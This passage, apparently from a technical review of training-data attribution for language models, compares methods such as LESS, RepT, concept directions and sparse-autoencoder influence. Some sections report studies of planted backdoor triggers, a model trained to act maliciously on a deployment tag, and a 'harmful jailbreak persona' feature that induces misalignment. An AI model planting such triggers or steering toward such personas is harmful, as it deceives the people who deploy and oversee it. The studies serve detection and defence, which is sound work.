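3. Average the 150 differences to get the direction $v$.
4. For each preference pair, subtract the rejected response's average activations from the accepted response's.
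5. Score the pair by the cosine between this difference and $v$.

This resembles Projection Difference but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own. That suits preference training, which explicitly pushes the model away from the rejected response. Comparing responses to the same prompt also removes much of the effect of the prompt's subject. As a check, Xiao and Aranguri added $v$ to the earlier checkpoint's activations. Compliance rose from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a distracting instruction and barely changed on those without one.

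They compared the direction with LESS, a gradient method that adjusts for the Adam optimiser and uses cosine similarity. They gave LESS the same 150 prompts with harmful and harmless responses as queries, so both methods contrasted the two kinds of response. For a third ranking, a language model graded how much more toxic each pair's accepted response was than its rejected one. They then either removed the highest-ranked pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint.

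The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on 120 separate test prompts, with 100 responses to each. With the data unchanged, it was 7.63%.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Concept direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
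| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Neither method was better in every test. The concept direction gave the lowest rate for each type of change, 2.86% after removing 30,000 pairs and 1.66% after swapping 30,000. But LESS did better at 3,000 removals and much better at 12,000 swaps.

The paper's confidence intervals are at most about half a point on either side, but they reflect variation between test prompts, not between training runs. Removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, so a difference of a point or so between two methods could be chance. Two gaps between LESS and the concept direction are clearly larger than that. The concept direction did better by 2.9 points when 30,000 pairs were removed, and LESS did better by 3.8 points when 12,000 were swapped.

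Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores measure local sensitivity and become noisy for examples unlike the query, while activation similarity stays meaningful further down the ranking. The removal results fit this explanation, but the swapping results don't, because LESS stayed at about 2.5% when the number of swaps rose from 12,000 to 30,000. Repeating the runs with new seeds would show whether the poor result after removing 30,000 pairs came from the ranking or from chance.

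Swapping 12,000 or 30,000 random pairs also lowered the harmful rate, from 7.63% to about 5%. Wrong labels may weaken preference training and leave the model closer to the earlier checkpoint, which almost never complied. The model's accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 72.5% to between 68% and 70% after 30,000 swaps, regardless of the ranking used. Random swaps are therefore a fairer baseline for the other swaps than the original harmful rate.

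The concept direction was the cheapest method, scoring the whole dataset in 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor for about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the toxicity judge cost about $500. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, for which Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidates and sampled at least 100 responses to each. LESS and the concept direction both depend on that search, but the toxicity judge doesn't.

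They also used the rankings to find which of the 20 language models that wrote the responses contributed most to the problem. For each ranking, they removed all data from the four models most over-represented among its top 3,000 pairs. The harmful rate fell to 2.33% for the concept direction, 3.03% for the judge and 3.28% for LESS. A variant that compared each pair with the 150 directions separately and kept the highest cosine reached 1.17%. When they removed 30,000 individual pairs instead, this variant reached only 4.52%, worse than the averaged direction. The score that best identifies harmful sources therefore may not be the best for selecting individual pairs to remove.

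### Finding planted examples

Advantages over gradient methods are larger in tests that score a ranking against labels. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes RepT, which compares activations and their gradients instead of parameter gradients. The same four researchers had earlier found that gradient scores ranked a harmful example first only 0.1% of the time in one Llama 2 test.

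RepT builds a vector for each text by joining two parts, the activations $H$ at the last token of the prompt and the loss gradient $g$ with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. The score is the cosine between two such vectors. Before scaling by length, it is

$$H_q \cdot H_z + g_q \cdot g_z$$

In a single linear layer, a parameter-gradient score multiplies the overlap of the inputs by the overlap of the error signals, so either one can reduce the score to zero. RepT adds two similar quantities, so an example can score high from similar activations alone. If the activations $H$ and gradients $g$ all have length one, two texts with identical activations and perpendicular gradients get a RepT score of 0.5, while multiplying the two overlaps gives 0. Features that overlap in the activations can therefore contribute to a RepT score even if training on the example would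 not move the model in the query's direction.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on ordinary instructions mixed with planted examples. In one test, 250 of 5,000 examples were harmful. In another, 250 of 5,000 prompts began with the trigger "TY", and the sentiment of their responses was altered. In a third, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a factual error, such as giving sodium's symbol, Na, for silver. The table shows the share of planted examples in the top 100, with the range across the three models.

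| Planted examples | RepT | Best gradient method | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 98–100% | 43–56% | 5% |
| Trigger "TY" | 99.9–100% | 5–10% | 5% |
| Factual errors | 88–98% | 34–53% | 10% |

RepT was also faster than most of the alternatives. With LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, RepT took 0.37 hours to compute scores for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.56 for LESS and about 20 for an influence function. With full fine-tuning, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140.

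Li and colleagues did train models without the planted data. Llama 2, for example, gave harmful answers to 0.53% of the test requests after clean fine-tuning and to 100% after training on the mixture. This shows that the harmful examples as a group caused the behaviour, but not that RepT's scores predict the effect of removing any particular ones. Removing 50 of the 250 harmful examples might barely change the 100% rate. In that case, an accurate leave-one-out score would be close to zero for every harmful example, and a method that produced such scores could do badly on the planted-example test.

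The trigger test especially favours a method that compares activations, because the test prompts contain the same trigger as the planted ones. A search for "TY" would find every planted example without any information about training. But in an ablation on the harmful examples, activations and gradients worked better together than either did alone, so RepT does more than match prompts there.

Kowal and colleagues ran a similar test on a 33-million-parameter language model they had trained to respond maliciously to a deployment tag. They looked for features that had appeared during this training, without using knowledge of the tag, and ranked the examples by Concept Influence on those features. The best set of features separated the malicious examples from the ordinary ones with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. The method is useful for an auditor who doesn't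 know what to look for, but this test measures relevance, as the RepT tests do.

### Relevant documents that don't produce the behaviour

A document can strongly activate a concept and still be poor training data for the corresponding behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on the documents that a concept ranking retrieved.

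They first fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of these models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They compared each model with one trained on good advice from the same field and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were more active in the misaligned model. They then read the descriptions of the features with the largest shifts and chose about 30 candidates per model, including some that had become less active.

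About a fifth of the candidate feature directions induced misalignment when added to the activations of well-behaved models. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, more than fine-tuning on bad advice did. Randomly chosen features from the same pool had almost no effect. But how much a feature's activity had shifted did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour, so being active in a misaligned model is weak evidence that a feature causes the misalignment.

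Vetter and colleagues used the features that did have an effect to rank a million web documents by activation, much as Vector Filter would. The top documents were stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but it did when a language model first turned the same content into questions and answers. This held even when the data was derived from a different model's features.

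Ranking by activation thus found the right subject matter but missed something about format or phrasing that determined what the model learned. The experiment is limited because the web documents were a substitute for the developers' unpublished pretraining data. These documents may also have helped form the persona features during pretraining, even if brief fine-tuning on them has little effect.

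A small, unreviewed study of sparse-autoencoder latents (the entries in the autoencoder's dictionary) similarly finds that the documents with the most influence on a latent are related to, but not the same as, the documents that activate it most.

Plain-language descriptions of the examples have a similar weakness. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each piece of bad advice for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but the ratings correlated only moderately with influence. Choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by EK-FAC. The researchers could not convincingly explain why the most influential advice was so effective. A concept direction for any one of these properties might therefore miss part of what makes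 advice influential, even if it had no interference.

### What disagreement can show

Suppose we knew the true effect of removing each training example. Let $a$ and $b$ be the correlations of two methods' scores with those effects, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two sets of scores. The three correlations have to be consistent with one another, which requires

$$ar - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-r^2)} \;\le\; b \;\le\; ar + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-r^2)}$$

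The correlation between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions is about $r = 0.4$. At that correlation, if one method is fairly accurate ($a = 0.6$), the other's accuracy could be anywhere from −0.49 to 0.97, and we can only find out by retraining.

Disagreement does limit how good both methods can be at once. If they are equally accurate, neither can exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

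which is 0.84 for $r = 0.4$. This limit is too high to be much help, given how far most attribution methods fall below it.

Agreement between two rankings doesn't prove that they are accurate, because both methods can make the same mistake. Gradient scores computed from the same layers contain the same overlaps between features, so they may credit the same wrong examples. Two scores that use the same concept direction are both affected by any error in that direction.

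When two methods disagree moderately, averaging their scores can be more accurate than using either method alone. If each has an accuracy of 0.5 and their scores correlate at 0.4, averaging their standardised scores raises the accuracy to 0.60. If the scores correlate at 0.9, averaging raises it only to 0.51. Schoenegger and Roth also suggest combining methods from different families, but they did not retrain models to test whether the combination predicts better.

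Retraining can also favour one method if the outcome measure resembles that method's query. Kowal and colleagues took both their concept directions and their procedure for grading traits from the work on persona vectors. Suppose the evil direction and the judge both respond mainly to theatrical, villainous language. Removing the examples with the most such language would lower the judge's score and make the concept ranking look accurate. But politely worded advice to skip insulin could remain in the training data, and the model could still give it.

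The comparison by Xiao and Aranguri is less exposed to this problem, because LESS and the concept direction used the same harmful and harmless responses. Planted labels, like the known properties that Sindlinger and colleagues used, are more exposed, because a method can score well on them by recognising a type of example, even if the individual examples didn't change the model. In all of these studies, a concept score has an advantage when the label or the judge measures the same property as the direction. That advantage can disappear when the developer cares about a consequence of training that the direction doesn't describe.

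## Can sparse features or other estimators correct the misattribution?

In the read-out with two overlapping features, an example about the other feature has no effect after retraining to convergence, so a more accurate score would give it no credit. With three features in a plane, the effect remains after retraining, so a more accurate score would still credit the example. Only a score that measures something other than the result of retraining could remove that credit. Proposed remedies change the basis for describing activations or gradients, restrict the parameters, or estimate the effect of retraining in another way.

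### Computing influence over sparse features

In *Correcting Influence*, Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) insert a sparse autoencoder into a language model to identify which of the autoencoder's latents account for a training example's influence. Earlier work divided influence among the tokens of a text, but neighbouring tokens depend on one another, so a token's score also reflects its context. Yu and colleagues expect latents to be closer to independent.

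The autoencoder splits the model in two. The parameters before it, $\theta_1$, turn a text into latent strengths $r$, and the parameters after it, $\theta_2$, turn $r$ into a prediction. Yu and colleagues hold $\theta_1$ fixed and compute the ordinary influence function over $\theta_2$:

$$-\nabla_{\theta_2} q^\top H^{-1} G(r), \qquad G(r) = \nabla_{\theta_2} L(r)$$

This leaves out any changes that training on the example made to the earlier layers. Concept Influence, by contrast, counts only changes before its chosen layer.

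$G(r)$ is a single vector, so the method needs a rule for dividing it among the latents. It gives latent $j$ the share $r_j \, \partial G/\partial r_j$, the latent's strength times the rate at which the gradient changes with that strength. Computing these shares one at a time would take a separate pass for every latent, but the order of differentiation doesn't matter, which allows a shortcut:

1. Solve for $s = H^{-1}\nabla_{\theta_2} q$ once per query.
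2. Compute the single number $P = s \cdot G(r)$ for the training example.
3. Differentiate $P$ with respect to all the latents in one backward pass, multiply each derivative by the latent's strength, and reverse the sign.

For one query and one training example, the shortcut reduced the time from about 40 to 2.2 seconds on Llama 3.2 1B, and from about 60 to 4.4 seconds on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

The shares need not add up to the example's influence, because $G$ is generally not linear in $r$. Suppose a read-out has one latent, output $vr$, target $t$ and squared loss, so that $G(r) = -(t - vr)\,r$. With $v = r = 1$ and $t = 1$, the model fits the example and the gradient is 0, but the latent's share is 1. With $t = 2$, the gradient is −1 and the share is 0. Yu and colleagues also derive an exact division, which averages the derivative over all strengths from zero to $r$ and gives the right answer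 in both cases. They use the approximation because it takes less computation.

To test the scores, they fine-tuned both models on multiple-choice questions. For each test question, they averaged every latent's score over the candidate training examples, then switched off the highest-scoring latents while the model answered. With the autoencoder at layer 10 of Llama, switching off 10 latents changed 38% of the answers on science questions from OpenBookQA, switching off 50 changed 65%, and switching off 100 changed 96%. Choosing latents by activation strength, by frequency or at random had less effect.

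This test identifies latents that the model uses to answer a question. It gives little evidence about which training examples led the model to use them, since Yu and colleagues did not remove any examples and retrain. A useful baseline would rank latents by their strength times the gradient of the answer's loss, which requires no training data. If that ranking did equally well, the test would give no evidence about attribution.

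Yu and colleagues also score only the 1–10% of training examples whose ordinary gradients are most similar to the query's. An example that feature overlap excludes from this group never receives a latent score. They caution that their scores are not equivalent to leave-one-out retraining, and they do not compare the scores with those from standard attribution methods.

### Are the latents really orthogonal?

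To support their premise, Yu and colleagues report that 98.67% of latent pairs have a correlation below 0.1, compared with 2% of pairs in the dense activations. But the autoencoder has 16,384 latents for activations with 2,048 dimensions, so its directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

Both facts can be true because the correlations appear to compare how strongly the latents activate across the data, not their decoder directions. For example, two latents that are each active on 1% of tokens, but never on the same token, have a correlation of about −0.01 even if their decoder directions overlap by 0.9.

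The measure can even give a better score to the dictionary with more overlap. In an autoencoder with 2,048 latents, which could all have perpendicular directions, only 75% of pairs fell below the threshold. This autoencoder and the larger one both activate 256 latents at a time, so an average latent is active 12.5% of the time in the smaller dictionary and 1.6% in the larger. Latents that are active less often tend to have lower correlations, whatever their directions.

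For the large dictionary, the geometry of overlapping features implies a typical overlap of at least 0.02. That is small for one pair, but two tokens with 256 active latents each have about 65,500 pairs. If the strengths are equal and the signs are random, the cross terms typically add up to 5.3 times the contribution of one shared latent. Two unrelated tokens would share only about four latents by chance.

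Inserting the autoencoder doesn't remove these cross terms from the gradients, because the later layers still receive the decoded activations. But it can show where the credit comes from. In the two-feature read-out, example B received a single-step credit of 1.2 for a query about feature 1. If we ignore how the residual depends on the latents, the method assigns all of this credit to latent 2. A developer can see that the query doesn't contain latent 2 and recognise this as cross-feature credit.

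A developer could go further and remove the credit by replacing the input overlap $h_q \cdot h_z$ with the dot product of the latent strengths, $r_q \cdot r_z$. Yu and colleagues do not propose this score, but the read-outs show what it would do. The table gives the effect of an example about another feature, divided by the effect of an example about the queried feature with the same residual.

| Score | Two features in two dimensions, overlap 0.3 | Three features in a plane |
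|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Exact inverse Hessian | 0 | −0.5 |
| Dot product of true feature strengths | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining to convergence | 0 | −0.5 |

With three features, the dot product of strengths gives the more relevant ranking but the less accurate prediction. It would help a developer find examples about feature 1 but would miss a real side effect of deleting examples about feature 2.

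### How errors in the dictionary become errors in attribution

The last comparison assumes we know the true features. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a latent may mix several concepts and that one concept may spread across several latents. These two failures distort credit in different ways.

Suppose the model has a single feature for harmful advice, but the autoencoder splits it into a medical latent and a financial latent whose directions overlap by 0.9. The query activates the first and a training example activates the second. The original dot product is 0.9, while the dot product of latent strengths is 0. Removing the apparent cross-feature credit would therefore remove credit for the harmful-advice feature that the two texts share.

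A latent that merges two features causes the opposite error. If one latent responds to both harmful advice and courtroom language, a courtroom text gets full credit for a harmful-advice query, even if the model's directions for the two features overlap by only 0.3. In that case, the correction would make the misattribution more than three times as large.

Sparsity can also keep a seemingly reliable latent from activating on text it should cover. Training penalizes each active latent, so the autoencoder may leave a general "bad advice" latent off when a more specific "skipping insulin" latent already describes the text. Researchers call this feature absorption. A ranking by the general latent would then miss some of the clearest examples of bad advice.

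An autoencoder also fails to reconstruct part of each activation vector, and that part can't receive credit. Inserting an autoencoder lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA from 72.8% to 70.4% at layer 11 of Llama, and from 77.6% to 76.8% at layer 17 of Qwen. At layer 13, Llama lost only 0.2 points. But switching off the 100 highest-scoring latents changed 66% of answers at layer 13, compared with 96% at layer 10, so the layer where an autoencoder least reduces accuracy isn't necessarily the one whose latents most affect the answers.

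Standard quality scores can't rule these problems out, since Shi and colleagues reported that random dictionaries matched trained ones on such scores. In a toy model with known features, we could check directly by comparing the credit computed from the learned latents with the credit computed from the true features.

### A dictionary of training gradients

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, applies dictionary learning to the training gradients themselves. The method needs no query. It looks for directions of change, called atoms, that many training examples share:

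1. Compute the gradient of each training example's loss.
2. Use EK-FAC to find the directions of highest curvature in each weight matrix, keep the gradient's components along them, and divide each component by the square root of the curvature.
3. Scale every result to length one and learn a dictionary in which each gradient is a sum of a few atoms.

Features can be easier to separate in gradients than in activations, because the overlap between two examples' gradients is the product of their input overlap and their error-signal overlap. If both overlaps are 0.3, the gradients overlap by only 0.09.

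However, the second step loses some of this advantage because it keeps only a limited number of directions. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 5,000 instructions and kept 50 directions for each of 136 small weight matrices, which reduced the gradients from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800. In the two-feature read-out, a low-curvature direction separates the overlapping features, so keeping only the highest-curvature direction would make their examples indistinguishable.

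To find meaningful atoms, Rosser measures each atom's coherence, which is the average pairwise cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use the atom most. Of the 500 atoms, 43 had a coherence above 0.1 and only five above 0.5. These five corresponded to short factual questions (0.725), grammar correction, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. Rosser concludes that atoms capture types of task more than topics.

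The coherence score is biased toward this result. Suppose each gradient in a group has length one and is the sum of a shared component and an unrelated remainder. If the shared component makes up a fraction $s$ of the squared length, the cosine between any two gradients is $s$. A coherence of 0.725 therefore means that the shared component makes up nearly three quarters of each gradient's squared length, as we would expect for examples of the same exercise. A feature such as dishonesty might account for only 5% of the squared length in otherwise unrelated texts. Even a perfect atom for it would have a coherence of 0.05 and fall among the 457 that Rosser considers mostly noise or broad mixtures.

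To test whether atoms affect behaviour, Rosser then added them to the model's weights or subtracted them, at five strengths in each direction. The table shows the highest and lowest percentages, across all ten settings, of 100 test answers with each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unmodified | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
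| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The rise in bulleted lists is unlikely to be chance, and it came from an atom with one of the lowest coherence scores in the test. The falls are weaker evidence, because a damaged model also stops producing yes/no answers, and Rosser reports that this model lost coherence at high strengths. Two of the increases, of one and five points, could be chance with 100 answers.

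An atom could pass this test and still only be a cluster of similar tasks. Applying the average gradient of 100 examples with bulleted lists to the weights would probably also produce bulleted lists. To show that an atom is a feature, we would want to find it in examples of different tasks and show that it changes the shared property without changing the rest of the answer. To test attribution, the developer would also need to remove the examples that use the atom and retrain the model.

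### Scoring one component at a time

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, compute the influence function's gradients and EK-FAC curvature over only the weights of one interpretable component. They mainly study induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns by raising the probability of "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier. For these heads, the query is the head's direct contribution to the correct next token in random sequences that repeat.

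They tested the scores by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters during the period when induction heads form. For the smallest model, they scored about a million training samples and selected the top 100,000. Leaving out these samples' gradients delayed the induction head's formation, and inserting extra copies sped it up. The same interventions on random samples had little effect.

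This is stronger evidence about training data than Yu and colleagues or Rosser provide, but it concerns how large groups of samples affect the speed of learning. Models trained with and without the selected data eventually reached similar induction scores. The head also continued to develop when Chen and colleagues left out a random 95% of the samples in the test period, so no small set of samples was essential.

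Many of the top samples contained obvious repetition, such as XML tags, LaTeX or meaningless repeated strings. But a control group matched on repeated word sequences and other properties, such as subject area, sped up the head less than the samples chosen by influence, so repetition alone didn't account for the result.

The scores also seem specific to the mechanism. When Chen and colleagues scored the same 100,000 samples against every head in the smallest model, induction heads scored roughly ten times as high as most other heads. Changing the data selected for one induction head also changed the other induction heads. This shared effect is probably consistent with correct attribution, since repeated text develops the same skill in all of them.

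Restricting the parameters removes credit from the rest of the network, but features still overlap in the head's input activations. The restriction may even make cross-feature credit noisier. In the earlier rough estimate, cross terms shrank to a fifth of their single-layer size if they varied independently over 24 layers, and a score for one component loses most of that averaging. Random test sequences help compensate because they vary everything except the repetition, so credit for unrelated features should partly cancel.

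A restricted score can also miss causes. A previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, can supply information to an induction head later in the network. Data that improved only the previous-token head would help the induction head but receive no credit in the induction head's score. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after an intervention while other heads became stronger, so the score for one head may not show how the model's overall induction ability changed.

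Chen and colleagues also apply the method to two sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia 70M. The top texts for a LaTeX feature contained mathematical notation, and those for a line-break feature contained many line breaks. These examples show only that the top texts are relevant to the features. The paper suggests scoring the autoencoder's own encoder and decoder weights for such features, but training the language model never changed those weights. To predict how retraining would affect a feature, the score would have to use the language model's parameters upstream of the autoencoder.

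### Sampling instead of inverting the Hessian

The remaining methods are meant to predict the results of retraining more accurately. Bayesian influence functions use the covariance between an example's loss and the query, an approach Lee and colleagues applied at different stages of training. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) develop a version for a single trained model. It samples parameter settings by taking noisy gradient steps, with a penalty that keeps them near the trained values.

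To a first approximation, the resulting score equals the damped influence function, with the penalty acting as damping. But the method never inverts a matrix and, unlike EK-FAC, doesn't have to treat layers as independent. If EK-FAC's approximations prevent it from separating two overlapping features, enough good samples could in principle remove the remaining error.

In both read-outs, perfect sampling with a very weak penalty gives the same result as the exact inverse Hessian, so it can't remove cross-feature credit that retraining confirms.

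Sampling can reveal cross-feature effects that gradients miss. In the earlier ReLU example, suppose the samples' pre-activations are normally distributed around the query's value of −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 16% of them are above zero, so the covariance is the same as if the ReLU were a straight line with a slope of 0.16. For the step that raised the pre-activation by 0.3, this slope predicts a rise in output of about 0.05. The true rise was 0.1, and the gradient score predicted none.

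On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score to compare the scores with the results of retraining on random subsets. Their method matched EK-FAC within the margin of error on larger datasets and did slightly better on smaller ones. Both methods beat TRAK and gradient similarity. But their method did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia 14M, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling parameters for language models.

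Which method is faster depends on the model and the number of queries. EK-FAC was about five times as fast as sampling on the image model, which had around two million parameters. On the largest Pythia models, sampling was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC for 400 training sequences and 18 queries. Much of EK-FAC's running time goes into the curvature estimate, which a developer can reuse for later queries. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain these larger models, so the comparison doesn't show which method's scores were more accurate.

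With too few samples, an estimator can credit unrelated training examples even when features don't overlap. With 2,000 independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard error of about 0.022. Among a million unrelated training examples, the largest estimate would be around 0.11 by chance. Successive samples are not independent, so the real error would usually be larger. Repeating the sampling can help a developer check whether an unexpected top result is due to chance before attributing it to superposition.

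### Recovering influence from groups of examples

STRIDE estimates the effects of groups of training examples and uses them to infer the effects of individual examples. Suppose only one of seven examples affects a query. We can find it with three overlapping groups if each example belongs to a different combination of them. If the groups have effects of 5, 0 and 5, the simplest explanation is that the example in the first and third groups, but not the second, has an effect of 5.

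Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, apply this idea to pretraining data. Let $M_{ki}$ be 1 if example $i$ belongs to group $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_k$ be the estimated effect of group $k$ on the query. They choose the influences $w$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Mw \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term sets most influences to zero, and here $\lambda$ controls its strength. Their largest experiment uses 1,000 groups for 11.4 million examples. If about 50 examples mattered, the theory would require a number of groups roughly proportional to 617. So 1,000 is plausible, though the theory doesn't specify the constant of proportionality.

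Measuring each $y_k$ by retraining would take 1,000 training runs. STRIDE instead freezes the model and trains a small "steering operator" for each group, which shifts the model's outputs based on the model's activations at one layer. Each operator is trained to improve predictions on its own group, leave predictions on a random sample of other examples unchanged, and produce effects that add up across groups.

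Dagli and colleagues say in their introduction that the operators are fitted to the results of retraining, but the training procedure uses no retrained models. The group effects are therefore predictions from small add-ons to a frozen model. Rewarding additivity could also hide real interactions, such as those between redundant examples.

Dagli and colleagues report that their method had the highest linear datamodeling score of those they compared for language-model pretraining, and ran more than 12 times as fast as the strongest baselines. They tested small models, with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. If the result holds up, developers could predict more accurately how changing the pretraining data would affect a model, without computing a gradient for every example.

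STRIDE does not use parameter gradients, but overlapping features can still affect its results. An operator trained on courtroom texts may also shift the outputs for harmful advice if the two have similar activations. Penalising changes to the outputs for other examples can reduce this effect, much as the rest of the training data does in the two-feature read-out. But all the operators use the same low-rank summary of the activations, and compressing the features into fewer dimensions tends to increase their overlap.

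Setting small influences to zero should make the list of top examples more relevant, since most cross-feature effects are small. But the total of these effects can still matter for predicting the effect of removing a large, varied group of examples. A sparse solution would either omit that total or assign it to a few examples that happened to belong to the right groups.
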